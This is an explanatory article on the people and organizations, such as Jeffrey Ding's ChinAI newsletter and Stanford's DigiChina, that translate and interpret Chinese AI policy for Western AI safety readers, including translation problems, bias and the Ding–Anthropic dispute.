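# Analysts and organizations that interpret Chinese AI governance for Western AI safety readers

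## Why Western AI safety readers depend on interpreters of Chinese policy

Interpreters of Chinese AI policy are the people and organizations that select, translate or explain Chinese documents about artificial intelligence for readers of English. Few people who work on AI safety in the West read Chinese, so most of what they believe about Beijing's rules, fears and intentions comes from a small number of interpreters. Five of them supply much of it:

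- ChinAI, a newsletter of translations that the scholar Jeffrey Ding has published since 2018.
- DigiChina, a Stanford University project that publishes primary documents in English.
- CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translates and analyzes Chinese texts for Washington's security officials.
- The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank whose researchers study how Chinese AI rules come about.
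- Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that reports on Chinese AI safety work and also promotes it.

### The language gap

English writing about AI reaches Chinese readers quickly. In 2019 Ding described a "language asymmetry" in which Chinese outlets translated major Western AI news within a day or two, and the pattern has held. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on the dangers of advanced AI, "The Adolescence of Technology". A Chinese summary appeared the next day on AI Era, a WeChat account with millions of followers. In *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026), a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI gathered 61 mainland sources on Amodei's essay and three other Western works about advanced AI. About 85% of the sources relayed the works without taking a position. Readership of Amodei's essay and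 of "AI 2027", a scenario of a US-Chinese race to superintelligence, probably passed a million.

Chinese editors left out parts of what they passed on. Only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four works. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but omitted the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. The fellow attributed most such cuts to individual editors and contributors rather than state orders. Chinese readers also depend on interpreters, but they have many more of them than Western readers do.

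Less Chinese material reaches Western readers than the reverse, though the gap has narrowed for official documents. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, recalled that Western commentators had barely looked at Chinese technology policy ten years earlier, but by 2023 they often published translations and analyses within days of a new policy document. Yet his list of notable documents includes a 2022 opinion on science ethics from the party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, for which he could give no English translation more than a year later. Speeches, interviews and arguments among Chinese researchers get even less coverage. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three senior figures in the field, says that as a result, people who read no Chinese sometimes assume China has no debate about AI risk.

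Machine translation makes Chinese documents readable in English, but readers still have to know which documents to look for, whether an author represents anyone else's views, and what stock phrases mean to the officials who use them.

### Who the readers are, and what they want to know

The Western AI safety audience includes researchers at AI companies, universities and nonprofits, along with the funders and officials around them. They worry about frontier AI risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose AI systems, through misuse or loss of control (when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system). They want to know whether China would accept limits on such systems, whether its scientists and leaders share the worry, and whether there is really a race. The answers matter for policy at home, because a Western slowdown looks reckless if Beijing would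 never join it, and much less so if Beijing fears the same things. On Carnegie Council's podcast *The State of AI Safety in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI recalled that after the launch of ChatGPT, influential voices framed AI as a zero-sum contest and argued that China did not care about the risks or was unlikely to act on them. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes another common belief, that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across the board, wins a permanent advantage. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a 2025 forum post addressed to the rationalist community, which overlaps heavily with AI safety, criticizes that community's record on China and collects predictions by prominent members that it counts as failures.

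### The kinds of text and their weight

A reader who sees "AI must always remain under human control" in a Chinese document needs to know who wrote it, because Chinese texts on AI range from orders that the whole bureaucracy must act on to remarks that bind nobody.

Decisions of the party leadership carry the most weight. In July 2024 the Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy about once every five years, and its decision called for a system to oversee AI safety. According to NPC Observer's *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* (2024), the party group that runs the legislature's standing committee met the day after the plenum to study the decision, called it a "programmatic document" and told the legislature's staff to advance the tasks in it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) treated the AI clause as certain to be implemented,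 though in a form not yet known.

Leaders' speeches have no legal force, but officials use them as guidance. In April 2025, for example, Xi Jinping addressed a Politburo study session on AI. The official summary included the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges", which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* identified as the government's first use of that phrase about AI. Eleven months later, the new Five-Year Plan repeated much of Xi's language on monitoring, early warning and emergency response, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) noted.

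One recent binding regulation that companies must obey is the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services, which is dated April 2026 in zh-ai-community's online index, *China AI Policy*. A rule's title alone does not show its rank. According to a Library of Congress guide (2014), "measures" or "provisions" may be an administrative regulation, if the State Council issued them, or a lower-ranking departmental rule, or neither. Laws passed by the legislature rank above both, and China still has no general AI law.

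China's technical standards for AI bind developers more in practice than their formal status suggests. Concordia AI classes them as voluntary. But Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media, points out that developers cannot legally launch a model until they have filed it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and met its standards. The CAC is the party-state body that leads on rules for online content and AI services. Colville gives the example of a 2025 standard for generative AI that requires companies to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. TC260, the committee that writes such standards, also publishes a looser document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached version 3.0 in September 2026. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) called the first version a roadmap, or even a wishlist.

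An expert draft is a proposed law written by scholars, with no official standing. CSET has translated one such draft AI law, and another group of scholars circulated one in 2023. These drafts are easy to mistake for government bills. For example, zh-ai-community lists two of them in what it describes as an index of official documents.

Reports by state-affiliated think tanks show what the bureaucracy's advisers are discussing. In September 2024 CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, published a report on the safety of large AI models that covered loss of control and help with chemical or biological weapons. An expert writing for Brookings cautions that interest groups often use such reports to push their own preferences, so a report read on its own can mislead.

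Little compels companies to keep their public pledges. Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer, signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and 17 Chinese companies made a domestic pledge that December.

Scholars' opinions are the hardest to weigh. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the state-backed Beijing Academy of AI, signed the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that prominent people sometimes repeat a message on instruction, and that some may want to be seen as farsighted technologists. But experts can speak fairly freely where the leadership has not made up its mind, and the essay draws mostly on speeches given in Chinese to Chinese audiences, which are unlikely to be a show for foreigners. Even sincere opinions may not influence policy. In a War on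 the Rocks article, one scholar finds that foreign policy experts' influence depends on how close they are to the party-state and whether leaders want advice at the time.

The same words can gain authority when they move from one of these kinds of text to another. In September 2021, an expert committee under the science ministry included the principle of human control over AI in a set of ethical norms. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, considers this soft law from a single ministry. When Xi included almost the same sentence in his Global AI Governance Initiative two years later, it became, in Sheehan's view, a principle of the top leadership.

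More authoritative Chinese policy documents tend to be less detailed. The Five-Year Plan is among the most authoritative, and the only concrete AI risks Concordia AI found in it were data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. The first TC260 framework, which is not binding, says that AI might one day acquire resources, reproduce itself and compete with humans for control. An interpreter can quote either document accurately, but the choice will affect whether readers think Beijing takes loss of control seriously or hardly considers it.

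### Anquan: one word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", including the political security of the party-state. English-speaking specialists distinguish "AI safety", which suggests preventing accidents and loss of control, from "AI security", which suggests protection against hackers, spies and hostile states.

The Third Plenum's clause on AI shows why it matters whether *anquan* is translated as "safety" or "security". Its key phrase is 人工智能安全监管制度 (word for word, "artificial intelligence *anquan* supervision-and-regulation system"). The party's official English version translates this as "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", and Sheehan translates it more directly as "AI safety supervision and regulation system". Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenum's Resolution on Reforms* (2024) uses "AI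 security supervision system". Some analysts write "safety/security" where the Chinese is ambiguous, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* did when covering remarks by the head of the CAC on the same decision.

| Rendering of the phrase | What an English reader would probably infer |
|---|---|
| AI safety supervision system | Beijing wants to stop AI systems from causing disasters or escaping control, much as Western AI safety institutes do. |
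| AI security supervision system | Beijing wants to protect the state from cyberattacks, foreign pressure and dangerous political content. |
| AI safety/security supervision system | The Chinese leaves the question open, and only the context can answer it. |

Here the context favors "safety", though it doesn't establish that the drafters meant frontier risk. Sheehan observes that the clause sits in a subsection on public security, near disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosafety, and that the drafters dealt with AI-generated content elsewhere. He concludes that they had large-scale threats to the public in mind. It is less clear which threats they meant. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, while an op-ed in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, came much closer to Western worries about the most powerful models.

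In other texts the political sense comes first. The 2025 standard for generative AI lists 31 *anquan* risks, and Colville notes that violations of "core socialist values", such as "undermining national unity", head the list. A company's good results on *anquan* tests may therefore largely show that its chatbot avoids forbidden subjects.

Translators have no common rule for choosing between "safety" and "security". CSET's translator chose case by case in the scholars' draft law, according to a note in the translation. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) rendered the title of a Chinese think tank's report as "AI Security White Paper". The English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* uses "safety" in its title but lists "equal emphasis on development and security" among its principles. Official usage has also shifted. Concordia AI pointed out that the plenum's translators chose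 "safety" where some earlier official documents had "security". In the talk *AI Policy in China*, Ng presented the clause to an AI safety audience with the official "safety" wording, and added that the party had classified the matter under both public safety and national security.

### Where bias can enter

Even an interpreter acting in good faith can give a biased account because of which texts they choose, how they translate and frame them, how much weight they give the author, who funds them, or their need for access.

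Interpreters must first choose what to translate, since nobody can translate everything. For its review of 2024, Concordia AI chose to cover experts who had voiced concern about frontier AI risk, and it acknowledged that others in China think differently. Readers who miss that caveat will overestimate how much Chinese experts agree about the risk. The Brookings contributor also distrusts selection by American experts who pick texts to support a story they already prefer.

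Terms other than *anquan* can also mislead in translation. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can equally mean "general artificial intelligence", which lacks the English term's suggestion of a machine that rivals people. China's counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) has studied, is called the China AI Safety and Development Association in English, but its Chinese name puts development before safety and describes a research network.

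People who misjudge the authority of a Chinese policy text usually overstate it, as when a headline calls a scholars' draft "China's AI law", but some understate it. Sheehan described Western commentators who dismiss binding regulations, arguing that Xi can ignore them whenever he likes, and politicians who use the regulations to make a political point. In 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer called China's rules a "wake up call" and warned against letting a rival write the rules for AI. Neither group pays much attention to what the regulations require. In *New Book Challenges Assumptions on Digital Governance in China* (Hendrix, 2026), two scholars of Chinese internet policy discuss a field split into "panda huggers" and "dragon slayers".

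Funding has a less visible influence on which topics interpreters cover. A funder who cares about catastrophic risk will pay for reports on it, and a defense ministry will pay for reports on military technology, so each will get a true but partial picture of China. Chinese sources also have their own interests. Zhang Bo, a founder of the AI field in China who has warned for years about unreliable AI, is chief scientist of a company that sells AI safeguards.

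Access is probably the hardest of these pressures to judge from outside. Daniela Stockmann, one of the two scholars Hendrix interviewed, said that the national face-to-face survey behind their book, which included questions on political trust, would now be impossible. She also said that the debate abroad increasingly relies on guesses about Chinese motives. Parton's *China Watching* likewise describes tightening limits on open information. This scarcity makes anyone who can still get meetings in Beijing more valuable, and gives them a reason not to offend their hosts. Analysts whose careers depend on hearings and contracts in Washington have a reason to be critical of Beijing.

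### Skeptics and enthusiasts of engagement

Engagement means talks, joint research or agreements on AI safety between Chinese and Western people or governments. Engagement skeptics think it does little for safety or mainly serves Beijing. Engagement enthusiasts think it is needed and that Western hostility is the main obstacle. Many interpreters hold neither view. In 2024, for instance, Sheehan considered binding international agreements a long shot but still saw room for narrow technical cooperation, modeled on the Cold War, when the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union to prevent accidental nuclear detonations.

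Enthusiasts and skeptics often accept the same facts. In November 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on frontier AI risks from a summit that Britain hosted. An enthusiast can take the signature as evidence of shared concern. A skeptic can answer that the declaration imposed no new duties and that Beijing feared exclusion from international rule-making, so it had every reason to sign regardless of what it believed about the risks. Sheehan gave weight to both readings and thought the signature was not enough to show which was right.

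## The ChinAI newsletter: one scholar's translations since 2018

ChinAI grew out of Jeffrey Ding's internship at the new Centre for the Governance of AI, which had advertised for interns, preferably ones who read Chinese. Ding was then studying for a master's in international relations at Oxford. In McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, he recalled joining to write a report on China's AI development and finding Chinese sources that few Western analysts had read. One was a 500-page book on China's AI strategy by the technology company Tencent and CAICT. Ding translated parts of it and emailed them to colleagues, who liked them, and the emails became a weekly newsletter. Ding was born in Shanghai, moved to Iowa City at three and kept up his Chinese at a weekend school. He now teaches political science at George Washington University,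 and ChinAI has passed 360 issues.

The newsletter's first readers were colleagues who worked on AI governance, and Ding has stayed close to that field. In early 2026, Ding was still recommending the Centre's reports, including two in the issue *China's Compute Year in Review*.

In his description of the *ChinAI Newsletter*, Ding writes that on many questions about Chinese AI, the people who know most are Chinese people writing in Chinese. He grants that journalists and China specialists bring reporting on the ground and background knowledge, but he would rather translate. Relying on translations is safest for subjects that Chinese authors discuss openly, such as chips, startups and model quality, and much riskier for what the party leadership privately thinks, because the people who know that don't publish it.

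### How Ding and his readers choose

In a typical issue, Ding features one Chinese text. He explains where it comes from, lists what he found interesting in it and links to a full English translation, then recommends four other readings. About one issue in eight is instead an "Around the Horn" edition. *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, from mid-2026, previews ten Chinese articles from the previous week or so, names the outlet behind each and links to the originals. Readers vote by email or in the comments on which one Ding should translate next, and paying subscribers' votes count for more. The earlier *Around the Horn (21st episode)* says these issues reflect "the whole purpose of ChinAI", which is to read what smart Chinese people are reading and writing.

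All ChinAI readers get the same content. Subscribers who can afford to pay keep it free for the rest and fund payments to contributors, a model Ding compares to those of the *Guardian* and Wikipedia. ChinAI therefore doesn't need money from a foundation or ministry with its own priorities on China, but it does need readers who enjoy it enough to pay voluntarily.

The vote limits the influence of Ding's own taste only a little, since he draws up the list. Readers do sometimes overrule him, as in early 2026, when they voted overwhelmingly for a CAICT report on AI safety. In *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, Ding admitted he had been cheering for an article titled "The People who Resist AI". The most lopsided vote he had seen came in 2025, for an editorial in the *Beijing Cultural Review* that contrasted America's "runaway tech capital" with the "human-centered" path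 of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*, Ding called some of its comparisons overly crude, but thought the journal influential enough among Chinese intellectuals to be worth understanding. Marianne Lu, a fellow at the American think tank RAND, translated the editorial. Its win reflects what interests ChinAI's readers and doesn't indicate how common its views are in China.

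The method favors recent, lively, public writing. Much of it comes from technology media such as Leiphone and Huxiu, and a lot of it is about companies. Half of the ten candidates in mid-2026 were about firms and their products, including a chatbot's new paid tier and the high return rates of companion robots. Laws, standards and party decisions seldom appear. When the State Council published its "AI+" plan in 2025, Ding's list included a technology portal's analysis of the plan rather than the plan itself.

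Safety is also a small part of ChinAI's coverage. Only one of the twelve *ChinAI Newsletter* issues that Ding lists from March to early June 2026 is about safety testing. In May, new results from CAICT's safety benchmark were among the ten candidates, but the following issue was about DeepSeek. Someone who read only ChinAI would learn a lot about how Chinese AI companies make and lose money but fairly little about what the law requires of them.

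### From overrated models to slow diffusion

In April 2019 Ding drew five lessons from the newsletter's first year. The most important, besides the language asymmetry, was that Western observers consistently overrated Chinese AI. Ding blamed sensational media, interest groups, and a failure to look at Chinese companies' technical work. His main example was an essay by the investor Li Guofei, who had interviewed insiders at Tencent. Li reported that the company's customer data was scattered among departments that treated it as private property, and that "pitifully few" engineers worked only on improving algorithms. Another article, published on Huxiu, argued that Baidu and Huawei were the only big companies really doing AI.

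In the same list, Ding acknowledged that public security was a large driver of Chinese AI and that two leading facial recognition companies, SenseTime and Megvii, were involved in the surveillance of Xinjiang. He also pointed to Chinese thinkers who worried about machines as capable as people, including Zhou Zhihua of Nanjing University, who argued that researchers should stay away from strong AI even if it is possible.

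The 2019 lesson no longer describes Chinese models accurately. In May 2026, Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper that argues for a much bigger American lead, estimated that the best US systems were at least several months ahead of China's. That gap is small compared with the one Ding described.

By then Ding had shifted his focus from the quality of Chinese models to how quickly countries put AI to use. He treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, whose benefits come from wide adoption. In the McKinsey Global Institute interview, he used the electrification of factories to explain why adoption takes decades. Factory owners first replaced the central steam engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts, with an electric motor. They then gave a motor to each group of machines, and finally one to each machine. Only the last step brought large productivity gains,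 and it required a new factory layout and new skills. He thought the important uses of AI in China might be mundane ones, such as inspecting knives on a production line, where leading Chinese companies had defect rates of about 1%, compared with 0.2% or 0.3% in Germany or South Korea.

This is also why Ding dislikes the phrase "AI arms race". He said that nobody speaks of an electricity arms race, and that people who talk about a race often can't say what the prize is. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* makes the historical case. Elsewhere he has written about a Chinese "diffusion deficit", noting for instance that China has strong cloud computing companies but its businesses use the cloud at half the American rate.

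### What a safety reader can learn from the CAICT translations

CAICT launched its AI safety benchmark in April 2024, and Ding, who translates *anquan* as "safety/security", has covered it since then.

The CAICT report that readers chose in early 2026 had authors from CAICT, an industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security. Ding was struck by how closely they followed foreign work. They cited a German research center's paper on jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and an international list of the ten worst vulnerabilities in language models. They also included 价值对齐失效, which Ding translated as "value alignment lapses", among the "unknown risks" of fast-improving models. That is close to the central worry of Western AI safety researchers, but its inclusion in a list of risks is little evidence of how much anyone in the ministries worries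 about it.

Ding checked some of the claims he translated. The report said DeepSeek had tricked ChatGPT into accepting invented rules in a game of Chinese chess, and he pointed out that the game was probably ordinary chess. The report also warned about KawaiiGPT, a tool for hackers that anyone could install in under five minutes, and he added an outside analysis that found such tools technically underwhelming.

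Ding's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (March 2026) is the more useful issue for a safety reader. It is based on a CAICT report that recaps July 2025 tests of 15 models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek.

| CAICT's rating | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

CAICT kept most of its results anonymous, so outsiders generally can't tell which company's model did badly. But in a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, CAICT found that 6% of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 model touched on sensitive categories, which it called a "new type of content security risk". Ding's summary doesn't list the categories, and in China they could well include forbidden political topics. Peking University researchers found that a prompt about the distance between two paths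 in a tree made R1 reason without stopping. CAICT also reported that one Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced harmful content 200% more often under attack.

A common Western complaint is that Chinese AI companies publish few safety evaluations. The complaint is fair, since according to Anthropic's paper only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any as of 2025. But the CAICT reports show that a government think tank was also testing Chinese models and rated two of them high risk. More testing goes on than the companies' publications suggest, though nobody abroad can judge its quality without names and full methods. The same issue of ChinAI recommended an interview with the legal scholar Zhang Linghan. According to the interview, Chinese frontier AI regulation doesn't require regular red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and relies mainly on researchers' ethics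 and quick reports to the government.

In the March issue, Ding also corrected his claim, made in 2025 and repeated in early 2026, that CAICT's benchmark was shrinking. The first version had covered topics such as a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", while an update in May 2025 reported only on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. Ding said he had missed the detailed tests of coding models. A safety reader who relied on the earlier issues would have believed that China's most regular tester was losing interest in serious risks.

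### The dispute with Anthropic

On May 14, 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published its paper on competition with China. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* noted that the paper came out while President Trump was visiting China and Congress was debating export controls.

Anthropic expects transformative AI, which it likens to a "country of geniuses in a data center", by 2028. Advanced AI needs enormous computing power, and according to one analysis Anthropic cites, the Chinese company Huawei will produce just 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Anthropic argues that Chinese labs still stay close because they smuggle chips, rent them in foreign data centers and carry out "distillation attacks", in which they use thousands of fake accounts to collect the outputs of American models and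 imitate them. If the US government stops these practices, Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and democracies would set the rules for AI. Otherwise, it expects Chinese AI to be about level with American AI by 2028, with automated repression in China and growing Chinese influence abroad.

Anthropic also presents this as a safety argument, saying that close competition would push companies to release models before testing them properly and make governments reluctant to regulate. The company supports dialogue with Chinese experts on AI safety, but thinks such dialogue is most likely to succeed when America is far ahead.

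Twelve days later Ding (2026), in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, disputed seven of the paper's assumptions. Ding, a churchgoer and former evangelical, compared the company's confidence to religious dogma and its deadlines to end-times prophecy. The comparison runs through the whole issue and probably did not persuade anyone at Anthropic, but Ding's underlying objections are substantial.

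Ding's most serious objection concerns speed. Anthropic wrote that a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding answered that more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies took far longer to spread, and that electricity changed armies over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He allowed that AI might differ if it speeds up its own development. But he pointed to an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built software without writing any code by hand, and for a time had to spend every Friday cleaning up "AI slop". A whole economy or army would need much longer to reorganize. The example also supports the opposing view, since three people building a product this way suggests the work is changing fast.

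Ding also doubted that China would put AI to better use than America if their models were equally good, given China's record with cloud computing. Here he overstated Anthropic's claim. The paper treats adoption as a separate front and says China could gain the advantage if it adopts AI faster. His objection to a choice between only two futures, one American and one Chinese, was stronger. The American company Perplexity, for example, offers its subscribers a model from the Chinese startup Moonshot.

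He conceded more on cyberattacks. Anthropic had argued that if a Chinese lab had been first to build a model like its Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit software flaws by itself, the party would have had first use of it. Ding saw "some validity" in this because Chinese rules on reporting vulnerabilities, though ambiguous, might require such a lab to report flaws to the government first. He was not convinced that a large American lead makes AI safer, and he warned that tighter chip controls would damage the cooperation that Anthropic says it wants, though he accepted that the controls might still be worthwhile.

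The two sides favor different policies mainly because they disagree about how soon AI will transform national power. The drawbacks of export controls emerge slowly, as China develops its own advanced chips and builds supply chains that later controls can't reach. Those drawbacks hardly have time to matter if the transformation comes by 2028, but they matter a great deal if it takes ten years or more, as Ding thinks likely.

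A reader raised a strong objection on this question in a comment under the issue. The reader had learned a lot from Ding's book but thought he made an analytical mistake by not taking seriously the prospect that AI could improve massively in a short time. Ding had joked that AGI is always two years away. That joke is less convincing now, since models have improved very quickly in 2026, and Anthropic could already cite Firefox, which used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Ding's claim about diffusion holds up better, because a model can be highly capable long before armies and factories learn to use it. But his evidence comes from technologies that could not help with their own adoption. Another commenter welcomed the issue as a necessary response to the AI industry's narratives about China. Anthropic does not appear to have replied in public.

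### Whether a translator can take sides

The Anthropic issue contained no translation. Its authority came from Ding's research on the history of technology, and knowing Chinese is not enough to predict how quickly AI will spread. Readers who trust him on what a CAICT report says have no special reason to trust him on export controls, although they may well find his arguments good.

His opinions could still affect the translations through his choice of texts. Someone who believes that Chinese AI spreads slowly might be drawn to articles on Chinese companies' troubles, and ChinAI has plenty of those, including articles on unpaid training fees, overhyped robots, and an AI agent with tens of thousands of users but fewer than ten paying subscribers. Someone who opposes Anthropic might pick Chinese articles that criticize it. Two of the ten candidates in mid-2026 loosely fit that description, one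 about hidden code that Anthropic had used to identify Chinese users and another accusing American AI giants of behaving like quasi-sovereign powers. In the same list, however, a flattering story that DeepSeek and Zhipu had trained their latest models entirely on Chinese chips was dismissed as "misinformation", and that spring Ding had devoted an issue to AI surveillance in Chinese universities.

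On balance, he has remained a credible guide. He states his views openly, links to the originals and corrects his mistakes, so skeptical readers can check his work. The bigger worry may be his incentive to argue more and translate less. His newsletter issue about Anthropic drew 68 likes, while none of the other eleven issues that spring got more than 28.

Ding wrote that he had expected more debate about the Anthropic paper, but that many of the people best qualified to criticize it now work for Anthropic or hope to. In testimony to the Senate, Tarun Chhabra (2025), a former White House official who is now Anthropic's head of national security policy, cited Xi Jinping's April 2025 remarks to the Politburo as evidence that the party knows where it is behind and is mobilizing vast resources to overtake America. Concordia AI had highlighted a warning of "unprecedented risks" from the same Politburo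 session. Xi's remarks support both readings, but Chhabra's leaves out the warning.

### ChinaTalk, Sinocism and Sinification

ChinaTalk, a newsletter Jordan Schneider founded and edits, relies more on interviews and its own analysis than on full translations, and draws on both Chinese and Washington sources. It interviewed Chhabra in October 2025 and Zixuan Li of the Chinese developer Z.ai a month later. Its review of the year, *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped*, reported that nearly every notable Chinese model that year was open source, and that engineers and executives repeatedly credited DeepSeek's example for this. The newsletter suits people in technology or policy who want help interpreting the news.

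ChinaTalk also publishes translations when they are useful to a debate. For *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, on Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, it chose a Chinese analyst who took the company's worries seriously. The analyst thinks Amodei's core argument is that highly capable AI is dangerous in anyone's hands, even though Anthropic has joined in America's rhetoric of competition with China. This reading of Anthropic is more generous than Ding's.

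Sinocism, Bill Bishop's newsletter, is for people who follow Chinese politics and policy closely. It published one article, in English and Chinese side by side, that contrasted Anthropic's plans for a record stock market listing with a growing American backlash against the company. Sinification translates essays by establishment scholars, often with an expert's introduction. One of them, Di's *China's AI Strategy*, recommends using state subsidies, financial support and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. That essay makes Anthropic's fear of subsidized Chinese AI abroad seem quite reasonable, though readers of ChinAI's stories about struggling startups will more likely side with Ding.

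### Machine translation

In 2024 Ding devoted an issue to whether AI had made translators unnecessary. It featured a piece from the *Financial Times*' Chinese site by a professional translator who found ChatGPT useful to consult but unreliable on subtle meanings. Her best example was a sentence from an academic abstract, which said there was "limited evidence" that bilingual children learn to speak later. In academic English, the phrase means the evidence is too weak to support the conclusion, but Google Translate and ChatGPT both translated it into Chinese as saying that such evidence existed, with some limits. A similar error in translating a policy document could lead readers to take a doubtful claim as established.

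She compared AI translation to McDonald's, which is cheap, quick and good enough for many people, but no reason for good restaurants to close. In *Is translation already dead in the AI era?*, Ding liked the comparison and placed ChinAI somewhere in between, likening it to soup noodles from a hole-in-the-wall shop that locals swear by.

Language models have improved a great deal since 2024, and translation work has changed as a result. Sinocism labels its article on Anthropic as translated by ChatGPT and edited by its staff. When a usable draft takes minutes, more of an interpreter's value lies in finding the right document and judging its significance. Ding's worst documented error was misjudging CAICT's benchmark because he had missed some of its tests, and even a perfect translation of the pages he had read would not have prevented it.

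## DigiChina: a university project that publishes the primary documents

DigiChina concentrates on Chinese government documents, such as plans, laws and draft regulations, while Jeffrey Ding mostly translates writing by Chinese journalists, engineers and investors. DigiChina usually publishes the government documents in full, names the translators, and often puts the Chinese original below the English.

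### From an informal group to Stanford

DigiChina began as an informal effort to explain Chinese laws and bureaucratic language to readers who didn't know Chinese or lacked the background, its editor recalled in the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*. Several people at think tanks, consultancies and universities started it, then took the idea to New America, a Washington think tank, which hosted the project from 2017. Webster was at Yale Law School's China Center, where he had worked on Track 2 dialogues (unofficial meetings of experts from different countries). Another founder, Rogier Creemers, taught at Leiden University in the Netherlands.

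DigiChina received its first large grant in 2018, $250,000 from the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, based at Harvard and MIT. In the announcement, *AI Initiative Supporting Project to Translate and Contextualize Chinese AI Policy*, Hwang complained that international discussion of China's AI policies often took place "in a vacuum", without access to what the government had published. The translators were volunteers. The Ford Foundation later gave enough to "keep the lights on for two years", as Webster put it, and DigiChina still names Ford as its major funder. By the 2020 American election, more than 40 people had contributed, and the project had published over 80 translations and analyses. New work began appearing at Stanford in March 2021 and the archive followed in October, according to New America's *Visit digichina.stanford.edu for new and updated DigiChina publications* (2021).

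DigiChina offers its translations to readers of every ideology, but its editor, Webster, has had a view from early on about how Americans misread China. He often heard people in Washington say that nobody can know what China is doing on technology because it is all secret, and he replied that a great deal is public for anyone who reads Chinese. He also hoped the documents would help people get past caricatures such as an "AI arms race", which he thought was useful for framing a debate but likely to prejudge the outcome.

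The project is still active in 2026, though it publishes irregularly. In March, DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) collected short essays on China's new Five-Year Plan by nine specialists, including CSET's translation manager. DigiChina had sent only two newsletter posts in 2024 and two more by November 2025. Webster said in *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan* (Hendrix, 2025) that translation had become "a little less important" to the project, which now preferred occasional reports on particular topics. Readers who want each new AI document promptly can no longer rely on DigiChina alone.

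### The 2017 plan and its most quoted sentence

China's State Council released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on July 20, 2017, and DigiChina published a full translation twelve days later. The translators were Creemers, Webster, Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group, and the analyst Elsa Kania (*Full Translation*, 2017).

The plan calls for Chinese AI to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025, and reach "world-leading levels, making China the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. It also calls for the value of the core AI industry to grow from 150 billion yuan to a trillion between 2020 and 2030.

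Much of that last sentence's force in English comes from the translators' choices. Chinese has no articles, and the adjective 主要 can mean "main" or "major". Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) had already used "a major center". Lis Siegel, who studies US-China relations at Oxford, explained on the podcast Computer Says Maybe in 2026 that readers have to work out whether officials meant "a" or "the", and she would not say which was right. The Chinese sentence also contains 总体, "overall", which China Justice Observer's *Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017) translated as "generally" and DigiChina's translators left out. Their version is defensible, but both choices make the goal sound a little grander.

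Other organizations then reused the sentence. The OECD's database entry, *National New Generation AI Plan*, kept "primary" in quotation marks. The *In Their Own Words* series from the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute republished the whole translation. CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* described the goal as making China "the world's leading AI power by 2030", a larger ambition than hosting the leading center of innovation.

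The rest of the plan is less triumphant. The State Council admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far less top talent than it needed. Companies were to choose their own technical routes, while the government would mostly guide, support and regulate them. The State Council expected AI to disrupt jobs and privacy, and wanted initial laws and the ability to assess AI security by 2025. The plan also discusses seizing a first-mover advantage, strengthening national defense, and detecting changes in the public's psychology to keep society stable.

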